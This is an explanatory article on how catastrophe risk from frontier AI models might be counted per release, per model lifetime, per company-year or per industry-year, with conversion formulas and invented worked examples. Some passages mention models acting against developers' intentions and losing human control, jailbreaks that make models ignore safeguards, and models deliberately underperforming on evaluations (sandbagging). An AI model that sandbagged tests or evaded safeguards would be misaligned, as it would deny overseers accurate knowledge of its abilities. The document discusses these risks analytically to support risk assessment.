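# Per-model versus cumulative accounting of catastrophe risk from frontier AI

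## What a risk limit is and why it needs a unit

Per-model accounting compares the risk from each advanced AI model separately with a stated maximum. Cumulative accounting combines the risk from several models, years or companies and compares the total with the maximum. The two methods can give opposite results for the same set of models. The choice between them matters most for catastrophe risk, which is the probability of an extremely severe event, such as mass deaths, that AI causes or makes more likely.

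Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies build them, and a single model can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer. A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, either by selling access to the model on its own servers or by publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy and alter the model. Large developers release new models or versions several times a year.

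Frontier AI developers broadly agree on which catastrophes to plan for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that act against human intentions in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers agree much less on how bad such an event must be to count, and how likely it may be before a company should hold a model back.

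### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk limit, which the literature also calls a risk threshold, is a stated maximum probability of a harm of stated severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The limit needs both X and Y, because with X alone a company knows which events to worry about but not what probability of them it may accept.

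A risk limit can use a single pair of X and Y, but regulators more often set several pairs, with lower probabilities for larger accidents. A Dutch nuclear rule cited in the paper limits the annual probability of an accident to one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, which reflects a particular aversion to large accidents.

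A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, with no stated probability of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes three developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's April 2025 policy sets a "High" level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit useful software flaws without human help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold comes closer to a risk limit because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it puts no figure on that harm. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

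Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's test, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it, is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. To apply either test, the company must decide how much risk is acceptable, and it does so without a number.

Two companies may also reach the same capability threshold and impose quite different risks. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared, none of which a test of the model measures. Risk also depends on the terms of release. In the risk model that Anterola and colleagues propose, the same AI can produce more expected harm when anyone may download it than when only vetted customers have access.

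The case for capability thresholds is practical. Evaluators can test what a model can do, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. A nuclear engineer can often start from historical failure rates of components, whereas an AI developer who wants a figure mostly has to ask experts. (Some regulators use a still cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act draws a line at 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such lines only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.)

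### Limits that inform and limits that decide

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider risk limits better founded than capability thresholds but less usable for now, and they recommend using both. A company would first define a risk limit, then build risk models (step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model. The risk limit may also enter the release decision directly, as one consideration among several.

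In either role, they argue, the limit should inform decisions and not determine them. If a limit determines decisions, the company does not release a model whose estimated risk is above it. Crossing a limit that informs decisions might only oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto, or to run another round of tests with outside evaluators. A company might even find that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than the limit does and keep the threshold anyway, because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits.

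The main reason for this caution is that the estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare, severe events are hard to estimate in any field. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict rule would also reward companies for low estimates, which they can probably obtain when the estimates rest on expert judgement. The paper suggests that regulators could check the estimates, or that different assessors could each judge one step of a scenario, such as obtaining a pathogen or spreading it, so that none of them controls the final figure.

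One of the paper's own arguments for risk limits is that a number fixed in advance keeps a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A limit that only informs decisions protects less well against this, since the company can set it aside for reasons it thinks of later. A regulator's veto would restore some of that protection, and Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. They also expect risk limits to play a larger role in decisions as estimates improve. But even a limit that only triggers a notice to the board must have a definite meaning, or nobody can tell when an estimate has crossed it.

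### The scope of a limit

A probability has a definite meaning only when its scope is specified. Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials, and concluded that anyone setting a limit must decide which harms count, over what period, in what place and through what kind of causation.

A limit that covers a narrower class of harms should be lower, because those harms make up a smaller part of the total risk. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. When the regulator merged them, it set a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI developer with one limit for biological attacks and another for cyberattacks could likewise stay within both while its total risk was as high as their sum.

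A limit's strictness also depends on the time period it covers. A shorter period leaves less opportunity for harm, so it needs a smaller number to be equally strict. If a company accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe over ten years and the danger stays constant, that comes to roughly one in 10,000 per year. A limit of one in 1,000 per year would be about ten times as lax. Forecasts depend on the period too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe before the end of the decade and 2% for one by mid-century. The two figures are consistent, but quoting either without its date would be misleading.

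Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month window may suit AI, since companies plan by the year and shorter windows are easier to assess. They caution that developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case the harm would fall outside the window. If a group starts work with a model's help in March and attacks three years later, an assessment that counts only harm within 12 months of release would miss the attack. This is a serious problem, because biological attack is one of the catastrophes that developers most want to prevent. One repair would be to apply the 12 months to the company's activity instead of the harm, so that the assessment covers all harm that a year's releases make more likely, whenever it occurs. Assessors would then have to look many years ahead, which would make the assessment harder again.

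The area a risk limit covers is simpler to specify. US nuclear safety goals measure the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit any connected system, so Koessler and colleagues think the limit may have to cover the whole world.

Causation is harder. At the least, they say, the model should pass the lawyers' "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without it. That test lets in a great many remote contributions, so a limit might cover only first-order effects, harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using the AI. An attack by a malicious user would then count, and the losses of workers whom AI displaces would not. The test can also let in too little. If three companies' models could each have given an attacker the same help, removing any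 one of them changes nothing, and the test clears all three. (A limit on added risk needs a baseline as well, the situation against which to measure the addition, and developers choose theirs in different ways.)

### Per flight-hour, per reactor-year

Aviation sets risk limits per flight-hour, and nuclear power sets them per reactor-year. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These limits count different harms over different units, so the smaller aviation figure doesn't show that aviation's limit is stricter. Even a single limit gives very different figures in different units. An aircraft that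 flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the aviation limit has a three in a million chance of such a failure each year, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft has a chance of about 3% per year.

Flight hours suit aviation because an aircraft endangers its passengers mainly while it flies, and reactor-years suit nuclear power because a reactor exposes its neighbours to risk all year, for decades. Neither unit works easily for AI. Hours of use are a poor guide because almost all use is harmless and a handful of conversations may carry most of the danger. A "model-year" is closer, but a company may have several models in service at once, and published weights stay in circulation after the company has moved on to the next model. The obvious candidates are a release, a model's lifetime, a company's year of operation and the whole industry's year, but a number that is cautious for one of them may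 be reckless for another.

AI risk has no agreed unit, and no developer or regulator appears to have adopted a numeric limit on the probability of catastrophe by the autumn of 2026. The best evidence on companies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the research group SaferAI. It scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria and found none that combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI and xAI came nearest, with figures for severity alone. More recent work gives no sign of a change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capability thresholds as the usual criterion for frontier AI and lists tying such criteria to actual harms as an open problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026)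 notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but leave most of the method undefined. A company may have an unpublished limit.

The figures in the American state laws are for severity. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his group used the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident because frontier AI laws use them.

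| Rule or policy | Harm | Maximum probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion | Flight-hour |
| UK nuclear principles | Death of a member of the public | One in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None | None |
| OpenAI policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | None |
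| xAI policy | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None | None |

Even a shared probability would not give these bodies a shared limit, because OpenAI's damage figure is hundreds of times higher than the others.

At least one proposal, from Anterola and colleagues, names a period. They want developers to compare misuse risks by expected harm per year. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, then add up the routes. For example, if a route has 1,000 attempts a year and $10 million of harm per success, and AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, expected harm rises from $100 million to $200 million a year, and AI accounts for the extra $100 million. They describe their input values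 as illustrative, and for biological weapons they judge the evidence too thin to support any number.

Expected harm also leaves out how the harm is distributed. An extra $100 million of expected harm a year could mean a hundred thefts of $1 million each or a one-in-ten chance of a single $1 billion disaster, and only the disaster comes close to a catastrophe under the state laws. A limit on expected harm could supplement a limit on the probability of catastrophe but not replace it.

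A yearly risk limit is still ambiguous unless it states whether it applies to each model or to all models together. Koessler and colleagues suggest a 12-month window, which fixes how long to count harm but not how many models share the limit. In their example, a company deploys one system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If the company deploys ten such systems in the same year, it is unclear from the window whether the 0.01% applies to each system or to all ten together.

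## Release, lifetime, year and industry: converting one risk between four units

Suppose each of those ten systems raises the chance of an attack by 0.01%. If they help ten different groups, the company has raised the chance by about 0.1% over the year. If one group accounts for all of the risk, and any of the ten systems would give it what it needs, the increase stays near 0.01%. Before a company can compare its risk with a limit, it therefore has to choose the unit of assessment (the thing whose risk it measures) and determine how far the separate risks overlap.

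### Four units of assessment

The smallest unit is a release. A per-release figure is the probability that one model causes a catastrophe, or helps someone cause one, within a stated period after outsiders gain access to it. The definition needs a period because a release has a date but no natural end. The figure leaves out the time before release, when developers run the model internally. During that time an employee could misuse the model, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could do damage while carrying out a task. Misuse by staff may be a small part of the total risk. When Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from cyberattacks under different terms of access, only internal use fell clearly inside the range they propose as acceptable for the most advanced models. But their estimate covers only attacks by people, not harm that a model causes on its own.

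A model's lifetime runs from the company's first use of it, including internal use, to the day the last copy goes out of use. If the model runs only on the company's servers, its lifetime ends when the company retires it. Some risk outlasts retirement, because a group that learned a laboratory method from the model still knows the method. A lifetime figure should therefore include harm after retirement that the model made more likely. Published weights have no retirement date, so an assessor has to choose a cut-off or show that the risk fades.

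A company-year covers every model that one company has in use during 12 months: its newest release, older models still on sale, models used internally, and weights it published in earlier years. The company can count either the harm that occurs during the year, regardless of when the responsible model came out, or all future harm from the models it releases that year. The second count is better for slow weapons projects.

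An industry-year covers every developer's models over 12 months, including open-weight copies that other firms and individuals run. No other unit takes in an attacker who plans with one company's model and writes code with another's. Someone has to decide which developers belong to the industry, and the resulting figure assigns the risk to nobody in particular. (All four units also depend on what counts as a separate model, which companies and laws define differently.)

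### The conversion formulas

Two risks are independent if one event makes the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that neither happens is then the product of the chances that each one doesn't. For any number of independent risks, the probability that at least one event happens is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Adding independent risks is accurate enough when the probabilities are small, but not when they are large. Ten risks of 0.01% combine to 0.09996%, close to their sum of 0.1%, while two risks of 50% combine to 75%, well below their sum of 100%.

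Converting between periods of time requires a hazard rate, the probability of the event per unit of time given that it has not yet happened. If the rate is constant,

P = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast developers should advance AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%, slightly below 12%, because a catastrophe in one month rules out a first catastrophe in any later month. Hazard rates of independent sources add, so an assessor can sum the rates of all the models in service, multiply by the time, and convert the total to a probability once at the end.

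The formula can also convert the total probability over a period into an annual one, which can be compared with an annual limit, but only if the length of the period is known. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI over a full-speed "takeoff", a period of rapid progress. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. If the takeoff lasted two years, the chance would be 50% in each year, provided control had not already been lost. If it lasted five years, the annual chance would be about 24%.

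Modellers often assume a constant rate because it keeps the mathematics simple. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow the compound Poisson process from insurance. In its basic form, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and each brings a loss of random size. They call this model simplistic and also consider risks that emerge or change over time. When the rate changes, the assessor adds up the hazard month by month and puts this total, the cumulative hazard, into the same formula. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research at full speed cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If a hazard of 0.01 a month fell by that factor after the first year, the two-year risk would be 15% instead of 21%. The 36% is an assumption of the model, and *Risk Ceilings and Development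 Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in such terms.

Both papers separate state hazard, which accrues for each month that AI stays at a dangerous level of ability, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. A company that makes two years' progress in one therefore takes on two years' step hazard in a single company-year, even if each release is no riskier than before. This increase would count against an annual limit but not a per-release limit. The baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also assumes that the two hazards contribute equally to the 75%, so either alone would give 50%.

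When risks are not independent, the exact total depends on how they are related, but it always lies between two bounds:

largest p ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest single risk, and it equals the sum of the risks only if no two of the events can happen together. When the probabilities are small, assuming independence gives a total close to the sum, so an assessor who does so will rarely understate the true total by much. The sum is an upper bound only if each model's figure includes what people can do with that model in combination with others. If testers assess every model alone, an attack that needs two models is missing from both figures, and the true total can exceed the sum.

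### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each model in service has a 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) chance per year of causing a catastrophe, at a constant rate and independently of the others. A company releases six models a year and switches each one off after 18 months, so it has nine in service at any time. The industry consists of five such companies. The risk limit is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), with no unit specified.

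A release carries a risk of 0.00125% over its first three months, an eighth of the limit, and 0.0075% over its whole lifetime, still within the limit. The company's nine models together carry 0.045% a year, more than four times the limit. The industry's 45 models carry about 0.225% a year, or about 2.2% over ten years. The industry's yearly figure is 180 times the three-month figure for one release, although the yearly risk per model is the same. Each model's risk would have to fall to 1 in 90,000 a year for the company's yearly total to meet the limit, and to 1 in 450,000 for the industry's.

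Suppose instead that the risk comes entirely from users, and that all of a company's users move to its newest model as soon as it appears. Each model then carries risk only for the two months before its successor arrives, so the company always has one model's worth of risk, however many older models remain on sale. The company's annual risk falls to 0.005%, which passes. The industry's annual risk is still the sum of five companies' risks, so it is 0.025%, which fails.

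| Unit | Risk if every model in service adds its own | Within 0.01%? | Risk if it follows users to the newest model | Within 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of a release | 0.00125% | Yes | 0.0008% | Yes |
| Model's lifetime | 0.0075% | Yes | 0.0008% | Yes |
| Company-year | 0.045% | No | 0.005% | Yes |
| Industry-year | 0.225% | No | 0.025% | No |
| Ten industry-years | 2.2% | No | 0.25% | No |

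The two assumptions also imply different effects from releasing models faster. If every model adds its own risk, a company that doubles its rate of releases eventually doubles its annual risk, but if the risk moves with users to new models, the annual risk stays the same, provided the new models are no more dangerous than the old ones. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, since some attackers will stay with an old model because its safeguards are weaker.

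If a company releases models at a steady pace, its company-year risk is the same whether it counts the lifetime risk of the year's releases or the year's risk from all models in service. Six releases with a lifetime risk of 0.0075% each make 0.045%, and so do nine models in service at 0.005% a year each. The two counts differ when the pace changes. If the company goes from six releases a year to twelve, the first count doubles at once to 0.09%. The number of models in service takes a year and a half to rise from nine to 18, so the second count is only about 0.06% in the first year. A company that accelerates therefore looks safer for a while if it counts only the harm that occurs in the year.

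The example also changes if the company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model. At a constant 0.005% a year, the model would reach the lifetime limit after two years and five times the limit after ten. If the company published the weights of all its models, it would have 30 in circulation after five years, and its annual risk would be 0.15% and rising. But if each model's annual risk halved every year, because defences improved or attackers moved on, the model's total risk would never pass about 0.007%, however long the copies lasted. Whether an open-weight model stays within a lifetime limit therefore depends mostly on how fast its risk declines.

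### When to add and when to take the maximum

The right rule for combining risks depends on where they come from. If each model could fail in its own way, the risks add. For instance, a model might act against its developer's intentions because of something peculiar to its training, and nine models trained differently give nine chances of that. Risks also add when different models reach different attackers, and they add across years because people make new attempts each year.

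Taking the maximum is right when the same attackers could use any of the models and would make the same attempt whichever they used, because a second model of equal ability gives them nothing new. The maximum also applies across companies. If the five companies in the second case above shared one pool of potential attackers, and each attacker needed only one model, the industry-year risk would be 0.005% and the case would pass.

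Most real cases mix the two. A new model may serve mainly existing users but also reach some people for the first time, because it is cheaper or because anyone can download it. Anterola and colleagues represent this effect with a multiplier that depends on how the model is released. They set public access through the developer's own servers at 1, vetted access below 1, and allow open weights to exceed 1.

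The company with nine models comes within the limit only if at least seven-eighths of each model's risk is common to all nine. Let f be the common fraction of each model's risk. Because the shared risk counts only once, the company's risk per year is 0.005% × (9 − 8f), which falls from 0.045% with no overlap to 0.005% with complete overlap. For the industry's 45 models to come within the limit, f would have to be about 98%. A company that claims its releases add almost nothing to one another's risk therefore needs strong evidence of overlap, and showing that most of its users switch models is not enough.

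### Shared causes

One cause can affect many models at once. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and the same jailbreak may work on several models. Suppose that the 0.005% in the example assumes working safeguards and that a jailbreak raises a model's risk tenfold. If it works on one of the company's nine models, the company-year doubles, from 0.045% to 0.09%. If it works on all nine, the company-year rises to 0.45%. Nine separate estimates, each with a small allowance for a jailbreak, would conceal the fact that all the allowances may come due together. (If the attackers who use it are the same people on every model, the maximum applies again and the figure is 0.05%, which still fails.)

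Successor models can inherit a flaw in the same way, because developers often reuse data, training methods and tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every model in the industry has the same hidden flaw, and that each model carries a 0.5% risk a year if the flaw exists and no risk if it does not. Each model's average risk is again 0.005% a year, so an assessor who looks at one model at a time would see no difference from the original example. The risk per company-year is also almost the same, at 0.044% instead of 0.045%.

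The difference appears over longer periods. Over ten industry-years, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 0.9% with the shared flaw, compared with 2.2% for independent models. With the shared flaw, the risk can never exceed 1%, the chance that the flaw exists. But if the flaw does exist, the industry has about a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade and should expect more than two. The average number of catastrophes is the same in both versions, but the shared flaw concentrates them in the case where it exists. The industry with the shared flaw would therefore more easily meet a limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, yet it hardly seems safer, since a society might recover from one disaster but not from several.

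Ten years without a catastrophe would cut the estimated chance of the shared flaw from 1% to about 0.1%, so later annual risk estimates would fall. If each model instead had a known, independent risk of 0.005%, the same ten years would give no reason to revise it. Citing a clean record as evidence of safety therefore assumes something like the shared flaw, an unknown condition that past and future models either all have or all lack. The argument is weaker if the next model is very different from the last.

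### The unit in published risk models

Most published models of AI risk estimate it per year or over some other period, and few estimate it per release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, sets out the fullest published method, which has six steps. Modellers choose a scenario, such as a criminal group that attacks small firms with ransomware, and break it into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate each factor for a world without language models. Then they pick test scores that indicate what a language model can do, ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. The result is the "total annual probability of at least one successful incident", together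 with its expected impact.

The risk is per year, but it isn't tied to a particular company or release. The experts estimate the value of a factor assuming that attackers have access to a language model and that a given test task is the hardest it can solve. Their estimate is the same whether one developer or five offer such a model. Of the four units, the figure is closest to an industry-year, restricted to one scenario and one level of ability.

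If five companies with equally able models used the method, each would calculate the same figure. That figure already covers all the attackers in the scenario, so adding the five results would count those attackers five times. A company could divide the figure by five to get its own share only by assuming that attackers spread themselves evenly across the models. The method fits the case in which users, and the risk they bring, move to the most able model available, and it would miss any extra risk from having more models of the same ability. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single scenario, but once they have linked test scores to risk, an assessor can look up the risk of each new release without repeating the exercise.

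SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. It models nine scenarios and expresses the risk in each as expected economic damage per year. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the risk above the level without AI, though Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Only one scenario was assessed by a panel of nine human experts, whose members disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the probability of success. This matters for aggregation because the number of attackers and attempts determines whether another model on the market adds risk or only replaces an existing one.

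The method does not yet give a total across scenarios. Its designers say that a "total risk" figure would be ideal for decisions, but credible estimates required so much detail that they covered fewer scenarios. Their categories of attacker, target and type of attack allow 560 combinations, of which the companion report models nine. The designers also leave out the term that would normally represent unmodelled routes to harm. Carpenter and colleagues regard such gaps as the central problem of AI risk analysis. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, and a sum over known scenarios cannot include the last group.

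Murray and colleagues account only partly for dependence between events. Within a scenario, they combine alternative routes with the formula for independent risks, and where two routes share a step they calculate it once. They describe ways to represent common causes more fully, including making several steps depend on a single factor, such as the attacker's skill, and using copulas, functions that link the chances of several events without changing each event's own probability. They did not use copulas in the cyber work. They also did not model the fact that attackers will presumably try more often when attempts succeed more often.

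They do name one common cause that could outweigh every other factor: tests may understate what a model can do. Evaluators may not try hard enough to draw out a model's full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either failure would lower the estimates in all scenarios at once. This resembles the hidden flaw in the invented example, except that here the flaw is in the measurement. The error would be worse across a series of releases, because a developer that used the same inadequate tests each time would repeat it, and adding more models would not average it out.

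Using illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would cause about $68 billion in extra expected cyber harm a year, before any benefit from AI in defence. Small crimes (phishing, email fraud and common malware) make up about 73% of this. The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, so they treat it only as a rough reference point for an annual total. They add up the routes of attack as if these were separate, but acknowledge that a password stolen through one may be used to start a ransomware attack counted under another.

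Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that monitors an AI system throughout its deployment, estimates the risk from its data, hardware and models, and intervenes when any of the three exceeds its share of a risk budget. The shares add up to the system's total budget, though Banerjee and Raju do not claim that the three sources are independent. The budget limits the level of risk at each moment, so a system could stay within it every day for ten years and still build up a large lifetime risk. Continuous monitoring would also show whether a rate estimated at release had changed.

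None of these risk models directly gives the risk from one company over one year. To get that figure from the SaferAI method, an assessor would have to estimate which attackers use the company's AI models, what they would use otherwise, and how the scenarios overlap. These missing steps support Ziosi and colleagues' description of risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

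### Cumulative accounting and "accumulative" risk

The philosophical term "accumulative" means something different from "cumulative" in this report. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the action of an AI far more capable than people. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Examples of these smaller harms include disinformation, mass surveillance and cyberattacks, which people usually discuss separately from existential risk.

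Kasirzadeh's distinction is about how a catastrophe comes about, whereas cumulative accounting is a way of combining probabilities. An assessor can apply cumulative accounting to decisive events, as the worked example does when it adds the chances of 45 models each causing a sudden disaster. An accumulative catastrophe, in which small harms build into a large one, could come from a single model that stayed in wide use for many years.

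The formulas in this section do not apply to accumulative risk. They combine each model's own probability of causing a catastrophe, and under the accumulative hypothesis there may be no such probabilities. Suppose twenty AI products each weaken public trust a little, and none could cause a collapse alone. Each product's own risk of catastrophe would be zero, and so would the sum, though the real risk might be considerable. The upper bound would fail because the products would cause the collapse together. The hazard rate would also depend on how much damage had already occurred, so the same product would be more dangerous in a fragile society than in a healthy one.

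A limit on accumulative risk would therefore need a measure of the state of society, such as the reliability of its institutions, as well as the sum of risk across models. Kasirzadeh says that setting a critical threshold for social harms would take risk assessment, historical evidence, expert consensus and regular monitoring, and she leaves the value of any threshold to other work. Murray and colleagues intend their method for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that arise through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

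## Can many acceptable releases add up to an unacceptable risk?

A company can keep every release within a limit while its total risk keeps growing. Call this the splitting argument. It has four premises:

1. The company or its regulator compares each release with the same limit and ignores all the others.
2. Each release adds risk that later releases do not cancel.
3. The developer chooses how many releases to make.
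4. The public bears the total risk.

The first three premises are enough to prove that a per-release limit does not bound the total risk. If every release carries the full permitted probability L and the risks are independent, the total passes any small probability T after about T/L releases, so a smaller L only delays this. With a limit of 0.01% per release, the total passes 1% at the 101st release and 10% at the 1,054th. One company that makes 12 releases a year would need more than eight years to reach 1%, and five such companies would together need about 20 months.

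The fourth premise explains why developers may not solve the problem themselves. A company that would bear all of the harm would have good reason to add up the risk from its own releases. Lawsuits and lost customers would make it pay for some of the harm, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company is worth.

Total risk might still stay low because new models are safer or because companies release few of them. We would then need to know how dependable those conditions are, since the per-model limit doesn't guarantee them.

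### Judging releases one at a time

The first premise fairly describes how a numeric limit would probably work. Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. In Ziosi and colleagues' version, the developer would show that the probability of one AI system causing a catastrophe stays below a threshold during a "deployment window". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, weak tests and safeguards that fail. These allowances all concern the model under review, so the margin would not cover the number of models. Company policies often don't combine even the different risks of a single model, and Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an open problem.

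One objection is that the number of releases doesn't matter. Koessler and colleagues think the risks could stem largely from a few high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Suppose a company makes 20 releases in a year, of which 19 are minor updates that each carry a 0.0001% risk of catastrophe and one is a major advance that carries a 0.009% risk. The year's risk is about 0.011%. Multiplying 20 releases by the per-release limit of 0.01% would give 0.2%, which is about 18 times too high. A regulator who simply counted releases would worry most about the company with the most updates, even though that company might be the safest.

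This is a good objection to counting releases, but not to adding up their risks, because a correct sum would show that one release accounts for most of the total. Major advances also recur. If five companies each make one a year, each carrying a 0.009% risk, the risk over a decade is about 0.45%. And a company can reach a major advance through a series of modest updates, which a regulator who looks only for large jumps will miss.

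### Replacement and defence

The second premise is the weakest of the four. When a company withdraws a poorly safeguarded model and releases a better-protected one in its place, the company's total risk falls. If the old model carried an annual risk of 0.01% and the new one carries 0.004%, the replacement lowers the company's annual risk by 0.006 percentage points, although a per-release test counts only the 0.004% from the new model. A new model can also help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers use them.

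Even partial cancellation puts a ceiling on annual risk. Suppose each release adds 0.01% to a company's annual risk and removes 20% of the risk that was already there. The annual risk then climbs towards 0.05%, the level at which the 20% removed equals the 0.01% added. In general the ceiling is p/c, where p is the added risk and c is the fraction that each release cancels. The company's annual risk levels off at five times the limit, however many releases follow. Cumulative risk still grows every year, and 0.05% a year comes to nearly 5% in a century.

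A company can count on replacement only if the old model goes out of use, which it can't ensure once it has published the weights. Credit for better defences is harder to justify. Other industries allow such offsets. Ziosi and colleagues mention the principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. But a model that finds software flaws does nothing to prevent an epidemic, so the credit should count only against harms of the same kind. The benefit may also come too late, because attackers can use a new capability on the day of release while hospitals and power companies may take months to install the repairs. The company would also be estimating its own credit, which it has an incentive to overstate.

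### What limits the number of releases

One economic objection to the third premise is that nobody can release a thousand frontier models a year. Leading models are expensive to train and test, each new one takes customers from the last, and business customers dislike rebuilding their products for every version. If the industry can make at most N releases a year, its annual risk is at most about N × L. A regulator who expected 60 releases a year and wanted to keep total annual risk under 0.1% could set the per-release limit at about 0.0017%.

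But N depends on costs and demand, which can change faster than regulators revise a limit. If the industry went from 60 releases a year to 120, the same per-release limit would permit an annual risk of 0.2%. A large training run is expensive, but it is cheap to fine-tune an existing model with a little extra training or to give it access to new tools. Customers may be just as happy with ten small improvements as with one large one, so demand limits the total amount of improvement more than the number of releases.

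A regulator could respond by reviewing N, the expected number of releases, every year. But a per-release limit recalculated from N is already a limit on the total, divided into equal shares.

### Adding up the benefits

The public receives the total benefit of these releases as well as bearing their total risk. If each release's benefits exceed its expected harm, then total benefits exceed total expected harm. On this view, a per-release limit leaves the total risk unbounded, but that does not make it unacceptable. People accept more road deaths as traffic grows, provided that the journeys are worth it.

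The reply is valid when benefits and harms are additive, meaning that the value and danger of one release don't depend on what else is on the market. Often they are not additive. Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, examined the usual practice of having separate teams value each part of a large public programme and then adding up the results. They concluded that this method generally gives wrong answers for complex programmes, most commonly by overstating the total benefit, because the parts partly substitute for one another. In one analysis of freight regulation that they cite, the method misstated the net effect on welfare by 300 to 400 percent.

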